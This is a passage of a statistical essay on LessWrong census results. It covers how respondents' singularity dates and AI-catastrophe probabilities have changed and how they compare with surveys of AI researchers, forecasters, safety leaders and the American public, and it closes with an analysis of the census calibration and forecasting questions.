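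Such an effect could explain the whole fall only if people with early dates had become at least three times as likely, relative to everyone else, to take the survey. At most a quarter of the 2016 answers were 2042 or earlier, compared with about half of the 2022 answers. Luck can't explain a difference this large. If the share had stayed at a quarter, about 34 of the 135 answers in 2022 would have been early, give or take ten, but nearly twice as many were.

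The dates also seem to depend very little on who sees the survey. Elo's survey targeted people who had left LessWrong for other sites, yet its upper quartile was the same as in Alexander's four previous censuses. Recruitment also varied a lot between the recent censuses. The number of responses tripled in 2023, when podcasts advertised the survey, and then halved in 2024, when a far larger share of respondents had taken an earlier census. Through these changes, the median moved by two and a half years and the upper quartile stayed the same. Rounding may hide some movement, but if recruitment could shift the median by decades, its effect should be clearer in these surveys.

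Slow turnover in membership is harder to rule out than a quirk of recruitment. Half of the 2022 respondents had found the community within the previous five years, so they weren't around for the 2016 survey. Between a quarter and a half were around then. Suppose a third were, and that they still gave the same spread of dates as the 2016 respondents. At least half of this third would have put the singularity after 2060. To produce the 2022 result, no more than about one in eight of the newer members could have chosen a date that late.

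A split like that is possible, since a forum increasingly devoted to AI may attract people who expect a lot from the technology. But it would reverse the pattern of 2011, when more involved members gave earlier dates. Another version of the turnover theory is that long-standing members with late dates got bored with the AI posts and left, but the census can't test this because it doesn't count people who have left.

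Many people probably changed their minds, and turnover probably added to the effect. How much each contributed is unknown.

The census asks respondents for an identifying code, which could help explain why the median singularity year fell. Some people use the same code every time, and Screwtape has kept the question because it sometimes makes it possible to compare the same person's answers across years. With enough matching codes, one could take everyone who gave a singularity year in both 2016 and a later census and measure how far each person's answer moved. If their dates fell as much as the overall median, changed minds would explain the fall, but if their dates didn't change, the fall would have to come from people joining and leaving the pool of respondents.

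Screwtape's results posts for 2022 to 2024 don't compare the same people's answers about the singularity year over time, and few people could be matched. Only 45 people in the 2022 census said they had taken an earlier one, and that may not have been the 2016 survey. They would also have to remember a code from almost seven years before. Pooling the three recent censuses would help. If 40 people had changed their answer, for example, at least 27 would need to have moved in the same direction for the shift to be unlikely to be chance. People who return for years are the most committed members, so their changes of mind may not be typical.

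A rougher test, which needs no codes, would be to compare the singularity dates given in any one of the recent censuses by people who had been in the community since before 2016 with those given by people who joined later. Similar dates would count against the turnover theory, because the older members would no longer resemble the 2016 respondents. Either they would have changed their minds or the sceptics among them would have left.

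### When will AI do the work of experts?

The 2023 census also asked by what year AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The median answer was 2030 (quartiles 2026 and 2035), ten years before the median for the singularity.

Part of the gap follows from the meaning of the two questions. An AI that can do an expert's work exists as soon as somebody builds it, but the world changes beyond prediction only if people also put such systems to use or the systems speed up research enough to cause that change. Respondents who think expert-level AI is a step toward the singularity must therefore date it no later than the singularity.

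The wording also makes the dates earlier, because it doesn't specify how many tasks, which experts, or how reliably. Of the 425 people who answered, 31 gave 2023 or an earlier year. The median stayed at 2030 when Screwtape tried removing them, though Screwtape conceded that people who thought GPT models had already passed the test had a point.

Many respondents also don't expect the singularity to follow quickly from expert-level AI. At least three quarters expected expert-level AI by 2035, but at least half of those who gave a singularity year said 2040 or later. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them expected a gap of five years or more. This is approximate because the two groups were nearly the same size but not identical. Unfortunately, the 2024 results don't include the question, whose dates are close enough to check.

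By November 2026 AI was improving at a pace that favoured the earlier answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and METR found it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. These are mostly software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't yet a dependable expert. Still, the respondents who gave dates of 2035 or later in 2023 would be right only if progress slowed or other expert work proved much harder to automate than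 software. The singularity dates are harder to judge this way, and even the most recent are from December 2024, before the rise from one hour to 27.

### Should the dates be converging?

In recent surveys, the lower quartile has kept getting earlier while the upper one has stayed at 2060, so the range between them widened from 25 years in 2022 to 27 in 2023 and 28 in 2024. Screwtape reads this as growing uncertainty, and complains that estimates of an event's date should ideally converge as the event approaches.

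Respondents disagree much less than they did in 2011, when the interquartile range was a hundred years. The range has widened recently, but by little enough that chance could explain much of the change. The widening is larger relative to the time remaining. In early 2023 the upper quartile was about three times as far away as the lower one (37 years against 12), and by the end of 2024 it was five times as far away (35 years against 7).

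Even so, the answers don't have to converge. Screwtape's intuition is about right for one person's uncertainty. Someone who updates correctly on evidence should, on average, become less uncertain about a fixed date, though surprising news can make them more uncertain for a while. But the range between the quartiles measures how much respondents disagree with one another, which could grow even if every respondent became more confident each year.

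The passing of time doesn't yet force respondents to agree. Someone who said 2025 will soon have to pick a later year or argue that the singularity has already happened, but three quarters of the 2024 answers were 2032 or later. Nobody knows whether the date is near. If the singularity is due in 2033, the signs should become hard to miss and people who gave late dates should move them earlier, but if it is due in 2150, there is no reason to expect agreement on that by 2024.

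New evidence can bring people's timelines closer together only if they made different predictions about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's progress about equally well, with the later group doing slightly better by a margin that wasn't statistically significant.

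One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that people can agree on how fast AI will improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities, but disagree on how well the scores predict its ability to replace humans. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date of around 2031 for human-level AI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. If both correctly predict roughly the same scores for next year, the results should not move either towards the other's view. Many LessWrong users probably disagree in the same way, and the useful evidence for them would be about AI's effects on jobs, research and economic growth.

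## How do their views on AI compare with those of AI researchers, forecasters and the public?

LessWrong respondents put the risk of a global catastrophe higher than skilled forecasters do, and they probably rate the danger from AI higher than the typical AI researcher does. Comparing them with the American public is much harder because pollsters mostly ask how people feel about AI, not how likely they think a disaster is. In the early 2010s, rationalists did not expect advanced AI any sooner than researchers did, but by 2022 they expected it sooner.

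The census question covers any disaster that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Outside surveys usually cover only AI and often set no deadline, and many include outcomes in which most people survive.

### AI researchers

The best-known figures on AI researchers' views come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who run a recurring survey at the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues. About 15%, or 2,778 people, responded.

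Each respondent randomly received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The basic version asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for the version that covered only the next hundred years, and 10% for the version that covered only disasters that happen because humans can't control AI systems.

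It is odd that the 10% is higher than the median for the basic version, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster. But different people answered each version, so rounding and a small difference between the groups could explain it. The mean for the basic version was 16.2%, three times the median, so a minority of researchers must be far more worried than the rest.

The team ran the survey again in 2024, but a year later the results were still "coming soon". In November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper on competition between AI developers, still cited the medians of 5 to 10% from the 2023 edition.

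Critics have objected to both the sample and the questions. A reader named lilly argued in a comment on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

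AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, responds to the first objection. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the word "extinction". The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

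That last check is the most convincing part of the reply. People who have barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because it worries them, so worried volunteers probably don't explain why the median is as high as 5%. Sceptics may still have stayed away, and AI Impacts concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. When it asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve replied, and two of them said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

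Some of the known bias pushes the survey's results toward later dates for advanced AI and lower risks. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher estimates of its risks. Despite its faults, this survey has a list of the people it invited, which the census lacks.

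Other surveys of researchers give a different impression, mostly because their questions differ. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI. The team also asked what worried respondents most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* takes the answers as a sign that existential risk doesn't seriously worry them. But someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at only 4%.

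In a smaller study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned. This could mean that learning about the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people are more likely to learn about them.

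In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, counted as a catastrophe, as did a loss of $100 billion. The census requires the deaths of nine in ten people, so the experts' estimates are not as alarming by comparison as they sound.

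### Forecasters

The closest match to the census question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects spent months exchanging arguments and revising their forecasts. The median superforecaster estimated a 9% chance that some disaster would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert estimated 20%.

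The two groups disagreed more about AI. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Extensive discussion did little to bring their views closer together.

The institute's 2025 follow-up gives some reason to doubt the superforecasters on AI. They had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. However, participants who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so the results are not enough to judge which group to believe about 2100.

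Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong competition record, estimated in 2022 a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. That is more than sixty times the superforecasters' figure for extinction by AI, though a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

The format of a question can affect the answers even more than who is asked. Karger's team gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. AI Impacts points out that nobody seems to have replicated this result, and doubts that people who write 5% mean something tiny. If the effect is real, it casts doubt on the census's 30% too, since its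 respondents also answer in percentages, but it would matter less for comparisons between groups that used the same format.

### AI safety researchers

People who work on AI safety give answers much closer to those in the census. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. In answer to one of them, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. That could include a future in which everyone survives but which falls far short of what was possible, so the 30% isn't a forecast of extinction.

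At a meeting in February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. One of them put extinction below 10% and considered disempowerment much more likely. The organisers chose whom to invite, and people who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to work in the field.

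### The public

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026). In an AP-NORC poll from the same month, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Labow (2026) also presented this poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

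The news that month was unusually frightening. On 8 September a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned and said neither company was acting responsibly. The next day Axios published Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Some of the public's apparent worry may therefore come from events that happened after the 2024 census.

A more basic problem is that the 73% is also a different kind of figure: it is a share of people, while the census's 30% is the median of the probabilities people gave. If every American thought there was a 2% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and found this alarming, Quinnipiac would report that 100% were concerned. Being very concerned about a 2% risk is reasonable when everyone's life is at stake. Conversely, a LessWrong user who has believed in a 30% risk for ten years may feel fairly calm about it.

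YouGov came closer to asking for a probability in October 2025, when it asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely". If "somewhat likely" means more likely than not, the median American is more pessimistic than the median rationalist, even though YouGov asked only about AI. But some people would use the phrase for a chance of one in five, and the question had no deadline.

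### Are rationalists more pessimistic?

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Population | Result | Comparable with the census? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2024 | Any disaster kills over 90% of humanity | 2100 | 236 LessWrong users | 30% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | Any disaster kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 89 superforecasters | 9% | Yes |
| Tournament, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 80 experts | 20% | Yes |
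| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 59 leaders | 25% | Roughly |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over | 2100 | One forecasting group | 25% | Loosely |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | A quarter of 2,778 researchers | 5% | Loosely |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Same | None | 1,321 researchers | 5% | No |
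| Bensinger, 2021 | Misdirected AI makes the future drastically worse | None | 44 safety researchers | 30% | No |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 | AI causes over 1 million deaths or a $100 billion loss | 2030 | 272 experts | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | No |
| YouGov, 2025 | AI destroys humanity | None | 1,770 US adults | 53% call it likely | No |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | AI threatens human survival | None | US adults | 73% are concerned | No |
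| AP-NORC, 2026 | None (asks about the pace of AI) | None | US adults | 64% say too fast | No |

Percentages without a description are medians.

The clearest comparison is with the tournament, where forecasters gave a lower probability to a much milder disaster than LessWrong respondents gave to a severe one. In the early 2023 census, the median probability of a disaster that kills 90% of humanity was 30%. A few months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given 9%, and its experts 20%, for a disaster that kills 10% within five years. Anyone with consistent beliefs should give the tournament's event at least as high a probability as the census's, because a disaster that kills 90% of humanity will almost always kill 10% within five years as well. Even the 20% figure from the early censuses was more than twice the superforecasters' figure.

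Rationalists don't appear more pessimistic about AI than AI safety leaders. The census median is five points higher, but the sample included only 59 leaders, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The recent censuses have no separate figure for AI, so they can only be compared with the survey of AI researchers indirectly. A respondent who gave the census's median answer and agreed with the researchers' 5% for AI would have to attribute another 25 percentage points of risk to nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. That is nearly three times what superforecasters gave for all causes combined, even though they were estimating the risk of a much milder disaster. It seems more likely that the typical LessWrong respondent gives AI well over 5%.

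At least one surveyed group has been more pessimistic than rationalists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a version of the AI researchers' question before the event began. The audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. The gap is partly because the audience had chosen to attend, and because they were surveyed more than two years later with slightly different wording.

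These groups may differ less on what to do about AI than in the probabilities they give. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The public seems to agree about slowing down, though CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans didn't want to stop AI development altogether. The recent censuses of rationalists have no equivalent question.

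### Were their dates earlier or later?

Researchers usually give a date for human-level AI, while most censuses ask about the singularity, which should come no earlier.

| Period | Researchers: even odds of human-level AI | LessWrong: median year of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–13 | 2040–2050 | 2080 |
| 2016 | 2061 | after 2060 |
| 2022 to early 2023 | 2060 | 2042.5 |
| Late 2023 | 2047 | 2040 |

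The first row compares the 2011 census with a 2012–13 survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted in 2025). The survey went to 549 people, including highly cited AI authors and attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, and 170 responded. Respondents expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, which would put it at around 2070 to 2080. The rationalists' date of 2080 is about the same or slightly later, despite their forum's reputation for expecting the singularity any day. Their dates also seem to have roughly matched the experts' in 2016.

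By early 2023 the order had reversed, and LessWrong respondents expected the singularity 17 years earlier than the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance. Part of this gap is due to timing, because the researchers answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the census respondents answered after it.

Another part of the gap comes from how the question is framed. In 2022 the aggregate date was about 2051 for researchers asked how many years it would take for the probability of such AI to reach a given level, and about 2068 for those asked for the probability within a fixed number of years. The census asks for a year, so 2051 is the fairer comparison, and using it cuts the gap to about eight years.

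Over the next year, the researchers' date moved 13 years earlier while the census median moved by only two and a half, which narrowed the gap between them. The remaining gap was small enough for the blank answers to matter. Counting the 2023 blanks as "never" would put the census median somewhere between 2040 and 2060, possibly later than the researchers' 2047.

In the 2023 census, the median estimate for when AI could do the intellectual work of experts was 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date of 2047. But the researchers' question set a stricter standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the researchers' survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date was 2116. The rationalists' dates are earlier than both, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which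 of the researchers' answers is used.

Some newer evidence counts against the later dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that surveys computer scientists, economists and others every month. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. The score could fall on later sets, which may be harder. By contrast, the forecasters in the Epoch AI study, who typically expected human-level AI by 2040, were mostly right about 2025's scores on tests related to AI research.

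The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave even earlier dates. Their median estimate for when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of today's jobs was 2033. Several said they would have named an earlier year if the definition had excluded manual work.

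## Are respondents well calibrated?

A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the things they are 70% sure of turn out to be true. The census has tested this since 2009 with a pair of questions. Respondents guess a quantity, such as a date or a weight, without looking it up, then state the probability that their guess is within a set margin of the true value. In a calibrated group, the average stated probability should roughly equal the share of people whose guesses fall within the margin.

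| Census | Question | True answer | Margin | Mean confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Year Edison patented the light bulb | 1880 | 5 years | 26.8% | 30% |
| 2011 | Year Newton published the *Principia* | 1687 | 15 years | 34.3% | 41.9% |
| 2012 | Year of Thomas Bayes's birth | 1701 | 20 years | 33.6% | about 16% |
| 2014 | Ten trivia questions | – | – | 47.9% | 44.0% |
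| 2023 | Weight of the Mars rover Opportunity | 185 kg | 10% | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| 2024 | Number of rail stations in greater Tokyo | 882 | 10% | 19.7% | 0% |

The 2012 share combines the results Alexander published for eleven confidence levels. The margin for Newton comes from a discussion of the question *What does your accuracy tell you about your confidence?*

Respondents were slightly underconfident in the first two censuses. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander reported that calibration was excellent overall among people who gave themselves more than a 50% chance of being right. Below 50%, stated confidence was a poor guide to who was right. The extreme answers were also poorly calibrated. Of those who said they were 100% sure, 28.6% were wrong, and of those who gave themselves a 0% chance, 16.7% were right.

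Some of the answers given 0% confidence may not be sincere. One respondent in 2009 dated the light bulb to 2172 with 0% confidence. They later explained that they disliked guessing and wanted one answer that was definitely wrong and one that was definitely right.

The next year, people who were about 50% sure of Bayes's birth year were right only 17% of the time, and Alexander called the results atrocious. He hoped that newcomers were to blame, but the roughly 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma did just as badly.

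### Everyone falls into the same trap

One reader had a better explanation for the 2012 result. Bayes's famous essay was published posthumously in 1763, when he would have been 62. Someone who knew roughly when it appeared and assumed he wrote it in his thirties would put his birth about thirty years too late. This accounts for only part of the error, since the median guess was 1780, but it shows how thousands of hours of reading about Bayesian reasoning could make someone more confident about Bayes's birth date without making their answer correct.

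The rover question had a similar problem. Opportunity weighed 185 kg, and 54 people came within about 10% of that, roughly half as many as the stated confidence implied. The median guess was 300 kg, and at least a quarter of respondents guessed 1,000 kg or more. Screwtape hadn't intended a trick question, but the total launch mass was 1,063 kg, so anyone who half-remembered that figure would have felt fairly sure and been far off.

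In 2013 Alexander had asked for the population of Europe. By one reader's count, 107 people guessed within 50 million of the continent's 739 million, while 165 guessed within 50 million of the European Union's 508 million, though some of those 165 probably just picked 500 million as a round number. One reader said that misreading a question is also a mistake, and that people should allow for it when they state their confidence. Another replied that the test was supposed to measure judgment about numbers, not about what "Europe" means. Both have a point, but an error shared by so many people is better evidence of a problem with the question than of poor judgment by the respondents.

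The Tokyo question is the extreme case. The median guess was 200 stations, less than a quarter of the 882 in Wikipedia's article, and no guess was within 10% of that number. If the probabilities stated by 240 people had been accurate, about 47 of them would have been expected to be right. If their guesses had also been independent, the chance of none being right would have been less than one in a billion trillion. But the guesses weren't independent. Nearly everyone imagined a much smaller network, and it was unclear which stations counted as "interconnected".

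Screwtape conceded that the question was bad but took some comfort in the mean guess of 729, which was at least the right order of magnitude. That mean shouldn't count in respondents' favor, because it depends on 33 guesses of 1,000 or more and on Screwtape's decision to discard a guess of 25 billion.

A reader of *2012 Survey Results* pointed out that a single calibration question is a sample of one question, however many people answer it. The group will seem overconfident if the question is harder than it looks and underconfident if it is easier. Only asking multiple questions can average out this effect.

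The 2011 and 2012 results support this. Alexander estimated that about 500 of the 1,195 respondents in 2012 had also taken the 2011 survey. Mean confidence barely changed between the two, from 34.3% to 33.6%, while the share correct fell from 42% to 16%. Alexander had picked a harder question in 2012, and it is very unlikely that the community had become that much worse at judging its own knowledge in a year.

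Across the five single questions in the table, confidence averaged 27% and the share correct averaged 20%, which suggests overconfidence of about 7 percentage points. But the gap varies so much between questions that the standard error of the average gap, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 5.5 points. A well-calibrated group could easily produce that result with five questions. Including the Europe question would probably widen the average gap, since Alexander thought those results were bad too, but six questions would still be very few.

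### The ten questions of 2014

Alexander asked ten trivia questions in 2014, which makes that year's census the best test of calibration in the series. A LessWrong reader analysed the 1,141 people who answered all ten in a usable form. On average they expected to get 4.79 right and got 4.40, so they were overconfident by about 4 percentage points per question. The reader also fitted a line through all 11,410 answers and found that each 10-point increase in stated confidence went with a 9.1-point increase in the chance of being correct. With perfect calibration, the increase would be 10 points.

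Those are good results. Alexander nevertheless thought that respondents had done terribly, because he looked at the questions one at a time:

| Question | Mean confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Densest planet | 35% | 18% |
| Best-selling video game | 22% | 7% |
| Barack Obama's home state | 71% | 82% |
| Norse god | 75% | 87% |

He thought people were horrendously overconfident on the hard questions and horrendously underconfident on the easy ones. A reader replied with a thought experiment in which a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and you have to guess each toss and say how sure you are. The right policy is to say "heads, 80%" every time, which makes you perfectly calibrated over many tosses. But if someone later sorts the tosses by outcome, you look underconfident on the heads, where you were 80% sure and always right, and badly overconfident on the tails, where you were 80%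 sure and always wrong.

Sorting trivia questions by how many people got them right has much the same effect. People can't know in advance which questions contain a trap, so even ideal reasoners will be too confident on the ones that do. The philosophy paper *Being Rational and Being Wrong* similarly separates whether people are "over-calibrated" from whether their confidence is irrational. In its terms, people are over-calibrated at 80%, for example, if fewer than 80% of the claims they hold with that confidence are true.

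This defence doesn't work for answers given with 100% confidence, because a calibrated person is never wrong about those, no matter how anyone sorts the questions afterwards. Of the respondents who were 100% sure they knew the best-selling video game, only 44% were right, so this group was overconfident in the ordinary sense.

Even ten questions are too few to settle whether the group as a whole was slightly overconfident or not overconfident at all. If the ten are treated as a sample of all the trivia Alexander might have asked, the 4-point gap has a standard error of at least 3 points. The result also depends on how answers were marked. Misspellings such as "Hawii" and "Mitochondira" counted as correct, and marking them wrong would have raised the average overconfidence from 0.39 questions to 0.54.

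Committed members were slightly better calibrated. People who had read the Sequences were overconfident by 0.23 questions, and those with at least 1,000 karma by 0.14. The reader combined nine signs of involvement into one score and found a correlation of −0.085 with overconfidence. With so many respondents, the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence. It also may not come from practice at reasoning. Respondents with high test scores were overconfident by only 0.15 questions, and in the 2011 census the more committed members reported higher IQs.

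The 2016 survey also had calibration questions, but respondents had to state their probability of being right without knowing how close an answer had to be to count as right. When a LessWrong user pointed this out, an organiser replied that changing the questions midway would mean taking the survey offline and joining two sets of answers by hand. The organiser planned to deal with margins of error during the analysis. The same respondents can look overconfident or underconfident depending on the margin chosen.

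### Scoring the 2023 forecasts

In the 2023 census, Screwtape added some forecasting questions whose answers could soon be checked. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024, whether the Dow Jones share index would be higher on 1 July 2024 than on 1 December 2023, whether language models would stop hallucinating more than human experts do, and whether Hamas would still rule Gaza. Screwtape scored these together with the rover question and a question about the respondent's own IQ, and published the results with the 2024 census.

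The scoring rule was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in time, so the median forecast of 60% scores (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. The Dow rose, so the median forecast of 66% scores (0.66 − 1)² = 0.12. Someone who gave both median answers would average 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

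| Group | People | Mean Brier score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored | 80 | 0.2129 | 0.008 |
| Read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 35 | 0.2118 | 0.013 |
| More than five years in the community | 39 | 0.2017 | 0.009 |
| Attend meetups regularly | 12 | 0.2138 | 0.015 |
| Members of the Guild of the Rose | 5 | 0.2323 | 0.026 |

The Guild of the Rose runs rationality workshops. Each group's standard error is its standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group.

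None of these differences is statistically significant. The groups are subsets of the 80, so each should be compared with the people outside it. Those who had read the Sequences in full did better than everyone else by 0.002, with a standard error of 0.017. Those with more than five years in the community did better than newer members by 0.022, with a standard error of about 0.016. A gap that large would turn up by chance nearly one time in five, and Screwtape compared several groups, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would require around 180 people in each group.

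Screwtape didn't trust the differences either, and noted that the best scorer (0.0876) had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, while the worst (0.4431) had read nearly all of them.

The standard errors also understate the uncertainty, because they account only for chance variation in who answered, and all 80 people faced the same six questions. If long-standing members happened to be more sceptical about the release date of GPT-5, they would score better on these questions but might do worse on others. The sample is also unusual, because Screwtape dropped anyone who had skipped any of the questions, including the one about IQ, which most people skip. That left 80 of the 558 respondents.

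Screwtape wondered what a normal Brier score would be, and a commenter replied that there isn't one because the score depends on the questions. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is very poor if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. But if someone had asked in 2016 whether there would be a plague in 2020, most people might have said 1% and scored 0.98, and 0.25 would have been excellent by comparison. On the rover question, anyone who gave themselves a 20% chance of being close and then missed got an excellent 0.04, despite knowing almost nothing about rovers. So the respondents' average of 0.21 isn't much of an achievement, even though it is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A meaningful benchmark would need another group to answer the same questions.

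The commenter also suggested replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, which measures how much more to trust one group than another. The two differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.9998), even though the first person thought the event was 100 times more likely. The second person's logarithmic score would be much worse than the first's.

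Respondents are fairly optimistic about their calibration. In 2024, 21% said they were very comfortable with calibration as a skill, 53% "sorta" comfortable and 26% not at all. Screwtape reported that people who had attended a full Center for Applied Rationality workshop were far more comfortable with it than people who hadn't. The published comparison can't be right, because it lists 81 non-attendees as answering "not at all" when only 51 people in the whole census gave that answer. The figures nearly match those for a different technique, so Screwtape probably copied the wrong row. When the 14 workshop attendees are subtracted from the totals, about 27% of the remaining respondents were "not at all" comfortable, compared with two of the 14 attendees (14%). With so few attendees, this gap isn't evidence of a difference.

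### Do they think they are cleverer than each other?

The organisers also test calibration in a way that doesn't depend on a single obscure fact. They ask people who reported an IQ how likely it is that their IQ is higher than that of more than half the respondents. This must be true of about half of them, so their probabilities should average about 50%. If people overestimate how they compare, the average will be higher.

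| Census | Mean stated chance | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54.4% | 77 |
| 2011 | 37.6% | – |
| 2023 | 47.3% | 127 |
| 2024 | 54.2% | 62 |

The two recent averages have standard errors of 2.5 and 3.3 points, so neither is clearly different from 50%. Well-calibrated respondents would average slightly less than 50%, because many people report round numbers and those who tie at the median aren't above it. Even so, there is no sign that respondents strongly overrated themselves in either year.

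In the early surveys, people with higher reported IQs tended to give themselves a higher chance of being above average, with a correlation of 0.45 in 2009 and 0.48 in 2011. In 2011, those who were above average gave themselves a 54.5% chance, and those who weren't gave themselves 29.7%. These results are better evidence on whether individuals know where they stand than an average answer of 50%, which a group would also produce if everyone answered 50%.

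Alexander's figures suggest that the 2011 respondents were, if anything, slightly overconfident, although he read their low average of 37.6% as underconfidence. If that average covers the same people as the two subgroup averages, only about 32% of them can have scored above average. The share can be below half because the question that year was about the mean, not the median, and a few very high scores (the highest was 204) can lift the mean above what most people report.

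The 2009 results may also have helped respondents, since anyone who had read them knew that the previous average IQ was 146 and could reasonably conclude that 140 was below average.

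## Do respondents avoid well-known reasoning errors?

In the 2012 census, respondents did much better on standard bias tests than the students in the original experiments, though more than half still got one of the questions wrong. Members with closer ties to LessWrong did better than the rest. The 2024 results were less favorable, but the tests were too small or too loosely worded to support firm conclusions.

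### The five questions of 2012

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, supplied the 2012 questions. Dan, a CFAR researcher who posts on the forum as "Unnamed", adapted five of them from psychology experiments. According to LessWrong's index, his analysis appeared on 9 December, two days after Alexander's results. In total, 1,101 people answered at least one of the questions.

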